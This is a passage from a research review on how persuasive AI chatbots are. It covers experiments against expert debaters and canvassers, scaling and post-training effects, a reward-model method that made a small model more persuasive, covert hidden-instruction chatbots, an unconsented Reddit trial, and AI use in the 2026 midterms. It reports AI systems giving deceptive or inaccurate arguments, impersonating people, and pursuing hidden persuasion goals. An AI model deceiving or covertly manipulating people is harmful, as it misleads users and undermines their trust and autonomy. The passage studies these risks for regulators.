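| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
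|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice; about 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved listeners by about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Talent, training and preparation clearly helped the humans, since the debaters were nearly twice as effective as the laypeople. But the debaters closed less than half of the gap between the laypeople and the AI.

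An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI in the same experiments. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, because a person with only about twenty conversations can score very high by luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. A rare human who can beat these models might still exist, but the researchers found no good evidence of one among 275 people.

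AI outperformed human persuaders on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed, who also had more room to move toward the position. Some listeners dropped out before giving a final rating, and in two of the experiments fewer dropped out after talking to an AI than to a human. This could bias the comparison, but AI still led when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who had left.

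### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI, as people have done in chess and other board games with the programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and reviewed their own past conversations, with a note of how much each had changed the listener's view. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

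The debaters learned to imitate the AI to some extent. Their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from no improvement. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. Eight hours of coaching is a short time to change habits formed over years of competition, so the result does not rule out larger gains from longer training.

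Another change, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies, eliminated its lead. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore created a version of the AI condition with a target of 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. AI without the limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than AI with them.

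The AI's lead in these experiments therefore came from how much it could write in a given time, and some of that lead may have come from the rules. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept the human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders compared with settings where people can paste in prepared answers. Campaign staff with a good library of answers might do better than these debaters.

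Even so, the slowed AI is hardly reassuring. It matched some of the world's best debaters, who had spent weeks preparing, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. It doesn't need to be better than a champion to argue with each person individually, at any hour and at little cost.

The AI used its extra words to supply more facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in their effect. Consistent with this, slowing the AI lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment by only about half as much.

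The researchers randomly assigned the speed limit but did not separately vary the number of claims, so something else about long, fast replies could also have persuaded people. The 89% describes averages for a handful of groups, and claims would explain far less of the differences between individual listeners. If claims are the cause, each additional one adds less. Roughly tripling them, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about four points, and on the researchers' logarithmic scale, the next four points would take over a hundred claims in one conversation.

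Claims can persuade without being true, as Claude's deceptive arguments did in the quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. In the voter experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes Rand: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But if listeners cannot tell the two apart, a persuader willing to lie has an advantage because it can always invent more claims.

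### From opinions to donations and signatures

People can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

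In the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 points more. In the November revision, the AI figure is 14.7 points, or nearly 15p per person. AI raised both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did.

The June version described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 points. The evidence that the AI raised more money is much stronger. Listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is evidence against the idea that it persuades better only because it presents so many facts. But the canvassers had to type, and they usually work by speaking.

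Several of the same researchers studied political action on a larger scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. In a conversation of about seven minutes, an AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition from a campaigning organisation, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive messages from the organisation.

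Compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that the AI's effects were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. They did not run their own test of human persuaders, and the earlier experiments differed in too many ways for a precise comparison.

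The researchers saw no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

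Neither correlation proves that the two effects are unrelated. With 15 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be confidently distinguished from zero, and with eight it has to exceed about 0.71. All eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there was little variation in which a correlation could appear. Still, the researchers have a plausible explanation for why the two effects might really differ. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI seems to have changed some people's minds and prompted others to act on views they already held.

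Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. Regulators who are concerned about behaviour and use these experiments to decide when rules are needed could therefore rank models or tactics in the wrong order. Opinion tests would also miss an AI that changes nobody's views but gets one side's supporters to vote.

### How long the effects last

A persuasive effect measured a minute after a conversation may be gone the next day. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American voter experiment, according to Vargiu and Nai, and about half in British experiments on policy issues, according to News Central TV.

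Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting all their listeners again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversations in their first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. When listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more.

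The remaining 1.9 points are more than a steady decline would leave. If an effect halved every month, only 3% of it would remain after five months and 0.1% after ten. Perhaps most people soon return to their old opinion while a few change it for good. But the figures come from different experiments, and the September survey was not preregistered. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't.

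How much this fading limits the harm depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only until polling day, and a fraudster needs it to last only until the victim has sent the money. Someone who hopes to change a society's beliefs gradually would have to keep renewing the effect or rely on the small part that lasts.

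### Paid attention, typed messages and strangers

Nearly all participants in the recent experiments had agreed to a conversation for money, typically about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey, and suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage at all. A chatbot that persuades 20% of the people it talks to, but gets only one person in a thousand to start talking, will persuade two people in ten thousand. Paid experiments measure the first of these rates and provide almost no evidence about the second. Repeated contact also differs from a single conversation, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which repeated contact had little effect.

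In the experiments, only one persuader spoke. Real voters hear from both sides, as well as from friends, newspapers and television, and they can ignore any of them. Vargiu and Nai say it is unclear what the effects would be in such an environment. If both parties in an election used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, but it would not if only one side had access to the best model, or if the model's developer decided which causes it would argue for.

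Written exchanges favour whoever writes fastest. People might do better in a courtroom or on a doorstep, because nobody can speak 300 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues add that rapport, the speaker's standing and physical presence may count for more face to face. They also cite evidence against expecting a large effect. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. AI systems can also speak aloud, so any human advantage in speech would have to come from something other than the voice itself.

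The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners. Much persuasion comes from people the listener already knows and trusts, such as a doctor or a close friend, and the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to them. An AI could also gain trust through months of helpful conversations, which a 14-minute experiment cannot reproduce. Listeners in the experiments with experts did not know whether they were talking to a machine, but the American voters did, and they were still persuaded. Earlier research, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so a rule requiring such labels might do little to reduce the effect.

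The stakes were also small. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is not against most people's interests, and neither is signing a petition they already agree with. The quiz run by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, since Claude's persuasion cost people money they would otherwise have earned, but Claude was competing with amateurs. The experiments with experts had trained opponents but did not ask listeners to act against their own interests. It therefore remains untested whether AI is better than a professional swindler at persuading people to hand over their savings.

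## What makes AI persuasive, and how fast it is improving

By 2026 AI was beating champion debaters at persuasion. To judge how much more persuasive it may become, and how soon, a government needs to know what causes the improvement. If the cause is larger models, officials can estimate the next few years of progress from published figures on computing power. But changes in how developers train and instruct a model can make it more persuasive without making it larger, and that improvement can arrive all at once in a routine update.

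### Larger models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Their three preregistered experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100. Some then talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to change their view, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its persuasive strategy and whether it had information about the person.

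The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The largest model had used an estimated 60,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a persuasive effect 1.59 percentage points larger (95% range 1.07 to 2.13). Because companies' models differ in more than size, the researchers also gave a set of open models identical conversational training. Among those, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points.

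A straight line fit the results about as well as a flexible curve, so there was no sign of a sudden jump at some model size or of a ceiling. But the line is straight only on a scale where each step multiplies compute by ten, so each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much compute.

This allows a rough forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, a fivefold increase is 0.70 of a tenfold step, and size alone adds

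1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points a year.

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold growth, which only moves the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year. The uncertainty about the 1.59 figure matters more, widening the range to about 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.1 points a year, a model with an effect of 10 points would take about nine years to reach 20. If a government took 36 months to put a rule in place, the effect would grow by 3.3 points in that time.

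OpenAI achieved about as much in less than eight months, apparently without making its model larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. They attribute the difference to post-training but could not see what OpenAI had changed. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which had used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute. Among models with their companies' own post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added only 0.3 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9. The forecast of 1.1 points a year therefore covers only one source of improvement, which may not be the main one for frontier models.

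### Prompts, facts and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested changes that need no new model at all. The table sets these beside the effects of size and post-training.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
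| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, companies' models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Telling models to use facts worked best of the eight instructions tested. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked worse than the basic instruction. Models were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim they made. The gain from the best instruction equals that from about two years of growth in compute, and is immediately available to anyone who can write a prompt.

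Personal information helped much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and political party. None of their methods of personalising messages added more than a point. Akbulut and colleagues cite another team's finding that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and suggest that the two teams may have meant different things by personalisation. Questionnaire answers also contain much less information about a person than months of private conversations, which some chatbots can now use.

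### How a small model caught up with a large one

The most important result for regulation concerns Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9 without altering the model itself. They used a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies.

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings before and after.
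2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much the person's opinion would change. This copy was the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies to every message the participant sent.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The gain comes from discarding weaker replies. If reply quality follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks replies perfectly, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Most of the benefit comes from the first dozen, and the gain is small if the replies are all much alike. This may be why the method added only 0.6 points to companies' models, which seem to give more consistent answers. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about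 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no detectable difference to persuasiveness.

With the reward model, Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much training compute. A law that imposed extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would therefore cover GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵, but exempt Llama, at 7.5 × 10²³. Lowering the threshold enough to include Llama would also bring in many models that nobody has adapted for persuasion. The same problem arises with other abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because of post-training.

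The result would be somewhat more alarming if a model running on a laptop had out-argued a frontier model without help from a larger one. The small persuader relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone copying the method this way would need OpenAI not to notice or not to object. They would also need the conversations, which at nine minutes each total more than 8,000 hours.

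Neither obstacle looks permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, so an open model could soon do the scoring. A company with millions of users could collect the conversations through its normal business, if it could measure whether people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model could only choose among replies written under a single persuasive strategy.

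### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system check their models' 466,769 factual claims, after confirming on a sample that its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered this share. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, and using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

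The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, instruction and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

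False claims do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, a rule requiring models to be accurate would protect people from misinformation but remove only part of the persuasive effect.

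Listeners cannot be relied on to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. The November revision of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the study with debaters and canvassers, reports a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's impression of having been lied to. People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate.

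### Which of the newer models persuade best

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers compared the share of people who ended up on the side the model argued for with the share among people who had not talked to a chatbot.

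In the second experiment, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied widely between topics and sides. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, the models ranked in the same order and Claude led Grok by 6 points. An earlier Claude model also ranked first in the August experiment. All the models in that experiment did better than a campaign advertisement, though participants spent much longer with the chatbots than with the advertisement.

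Chen and colleagues compared a plain instruction to persuade with the fact-based instruction that had worked best in Britain. On average, the fact-based instruction made no difference, because it had opposite effects on different models. It raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 with the plain instruction was about as persuasive as Claude with the fact-based one. An official who tested GPT-5 only with the fact-based instruction, which earlier research recommended, would have measured about half of the persuasive effect it could have.

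The researchers analyzed 4,790 of the conversations to look for the reason. When given the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call a state representative, and views changed more in conversations with such appeals. Citing named sources and statistics showed no connection with how much people's views changed. But the researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded.

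This complicates the idea that facts make AI persuasive. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked, so telling them to add more may only crowd out other approaches. The results could also differ because Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were.

Anthropic's models also came first in the experiments against expert humans, with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported this ranking. The models arguing about policy were told to rely on information, so the ranking may overstate Claude's lead if other GPT models respond to that instruction as GPT-5 did.

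### Tests by developers

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than a comparison without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The model stayed below the "alert threshold", which the company sets below its capability threshold to get an early warning. The capability threshold, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

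Gemini 3 is a counterexample to the worry that a new model will suddenly excel at persuasion. Chen and colleagues cite analysts who saw it as the largest advance in general ability in more than half a year, yet Google found no significant gain in manipulation. The model did reach the alert threshold for hacking. However, the manipulation experiment may have been too small to detect a gain of a few points.

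The detailed results from Akbulut and colleagues also show how much the findings depend on the test. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The results also differed between topics and between countries, so a model that passes a test on British policy questions might do more harm when it talks to Indian investors.

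Some tests measure whether a model will try to persuade, regardless of how well it succeeds. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, whereas in August 2025 even the most cautious model had tried about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, however, had become worse. Willingness can therefore rise or fall within months, and a persuasive model that refuses may become dangerous once someone removes its safeguards.

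### Why results from different years do not form a trend

Models moved people by 9.4 points on average in the British experiments of 2024–25 and by 12.9 points in the experiments with expert humans, which began in October 2025. This apparent gain of 3.5 points in about a year falls to 2.3 points when the comparison includes only models given the fact-based instruction. All the later models had that instruction, which had already produced 10.6 points in the earlier experiments. The topics also differed, since the debaters chose them in the later experiments.

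Studies also report their effects in different units. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a yes-or-no question about whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the same conversation raised the share on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. If a chart showed the 12-point result for one year and the 21-point result for the next, AI would appear to have become much more persuasive even though only the measure had changed.

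People who disagree at the start can move further (26.5 points versus 15.9), so a study that recruits only opponents will report larger effects. If the public becomes warier, the measured effect could also stay level while the models improve. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning about AI persuasion made people less susceptible to it.

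Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping an old model in every new experiment for comparison. Chen and colleagues happened to do this with Grok 4. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4's effect was 3.2 points larger than Grok's in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 6.0 points larger in November. Grok's own effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7 points, so comparing only Claude's raw scores, 15.9 and 16.7, would have hidden most of the possible gain. But the margin of error on the change in Claude's lead is about five points, and the November chatbots argued both for and against the increase, whereas those in August argued only against it. Governments cannot yet tell from data like these whether the best models are gaining one point a year, as the growth in compute alone would suggest, or several.

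## Evidence on AI persuasion outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. A campaign, a company or a foreign intelligence service has to start that conversation without paying people to take part, often while others argue the opposite. A government that relies on laboratory results may regulate too early if much of the effect disappears under these conditions, or too late if the harm happens where nobody is measuring it.

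### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, of Columbia and Yale, mention the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They tested what would happen if a company told its chatbot to discreetly pursue a political aim.

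The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and ran it on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For at least four weeks, they paid participants to use the chatbot for ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Participants' average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

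On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

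In some ways this was an easy test for the covert chatbot. Few Americans have firm opinions about UBI, and the topic is easy to raise in conversations about jobs, savings or automation. Participants also received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. But to avoid suspicion, the chatbot was instructed to argue for only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The table shows the results, with 95% ranges in brackets.

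| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the full set of questions, and was not distinguishable from zero on the $1,500 payment alone. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

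The main obstacle seemed to be that too few people encountered the arguments. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to meet an argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and suggested topics of conversation, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Other subjects would have offered fewer openings, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

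Low exposure explains only part of the weak result, however. The instruction raised the share of people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on each of them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The rest of the gap is most likely due to brevity, because the sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings saw 2.4 times as many of these short arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

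A hidden instruction to a chatbot can shift people's views when they discuss the subject at length. In a pilot on the same service, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media and secretly told some chatbots to argue that it benefits mental health. Participants who talked to these chatbots moved 0.17 standard deviations (SD) further towards the chatbot's position than those whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost vanished after nine weeks. The researchers had not preregistered this pilot.

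Some participants in the main experiment noticed the bias. On average, the covert group rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading. The group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although actual use did not fall. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation carries a commercial cost. They also think outside auditors could detect it by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers become more politicised.

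The experiment covered one issue, and the researchers expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections. A determined company might achieve more. It could train its model to persuade rather than just instruct it to, and its customers might have used the chatbot for years. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them warier. They were free to leave, as real customers are, but the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the first found so little effect, so it is unknown how long the main effects last.

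Even a small effect could matter if the chatbot had enough users. Suppose a third of voters used the same chatbot and its hidden instruction made one in a hundred of them switch from one candidate to the other. About 0.3% of all votes would switch, and the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.7 percentage points. That could decide a very close election but few others.

### The covert trial on Reddit

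A persuader can avoid the problem of exposure by going where people ask for an argument. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers summarize how they secretly posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025.

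1. A model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic AI, a personalised AI or an AI trained on replies that had earned deltas in the past.
3. For the personalised AI, another model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
4. The AI wrote 16 possible replies, and a model chose the best through a knockout tournament.
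5. After a researcher had checked the reply for harmful content, an account posted it, usually with a delay of about 15 minutes.

The personalised AI earned deltas for 18% of its replies, the generic AI for 17% and the specially trained AI for 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The personalised AI also succeeded more often than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. It did not clearly outperform the generic AI, which fits the small effect of personal details in the British experiments.

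These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The researchers assigned versions of the AI at random, but they didn't choose the human replies that way. The human figure comes from whatever members chose to write, including hasty replies, whereas the AI always posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because these had since disappeared. If none of those posts would have earned a delta, and the losses were spread evenly across the versions, the personalised AI's rate would fall from 18% to about 8%, which would still be three times the human rate. People also award deltas partly out of courtesy, and a delta doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

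In its replies, the AI posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, which may have made its arguments more convincing. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the lying made the trial more realistic, since people who use AI persuasion to cause serious harm will lie too. For comparison, Linch cites an OpenAI test in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones.

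The forum's users had not consented to the trial, which the moderators made public on 26 April 2025. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the trial "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. A statement in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* says the researchers failed the marginalised groups the AI had impersonated and damaged public trust in science.

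The researchers replied that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation, as The Decoder reported, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage more such experiments. The team decided not to publish, so no journal reviewed the results. This leaves regulators with a gap in their evidence, because an experiment that warns its participants may underestimate the effect of covert persuasion. Researchers can rarely justify an experiment without such a warning, but people who use covert persuasion for profit or power don't need an ethics committee's approval.

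### The 2026 American midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, American campaigns could buy access to models that had beaten professional persuaders in experiments. Most of the AI spending that researchers counted went on advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reported in May that at least $19.7 million had been spent on AI-made advertisements, about 1% of all advertising in congressional and gubernatorial races up to then (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By 4 September, it had found at least 164 such advertisements and almost $80 million of spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

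Spending to promote AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. This implies that the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. The Wesleyan researchers find AI-made advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, so they miss some, and part of the apparent growth may come from closer scrutiny. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the advertisements. Their share had been about 80% in mid-October, according to Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*.

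These advertisements reveal little about the ability that the experiments measured. AI can make a video cheaper to produce or show a politician doing something that never happened, but viewers cannot argue with a video. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, a Democrat, won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates.

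Chatbots that text voters resemble the experiments more closely. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), they can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one.

Few voters reply when campaign chatbots text them. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a 1.7% response rate in another campaign. Companies that sell these services give similar or higher figures. CMOtech describes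 a campaign in which nearly 71,000 texts had a 2% response rate and brought in 115 donations, about one for every 600 texts.

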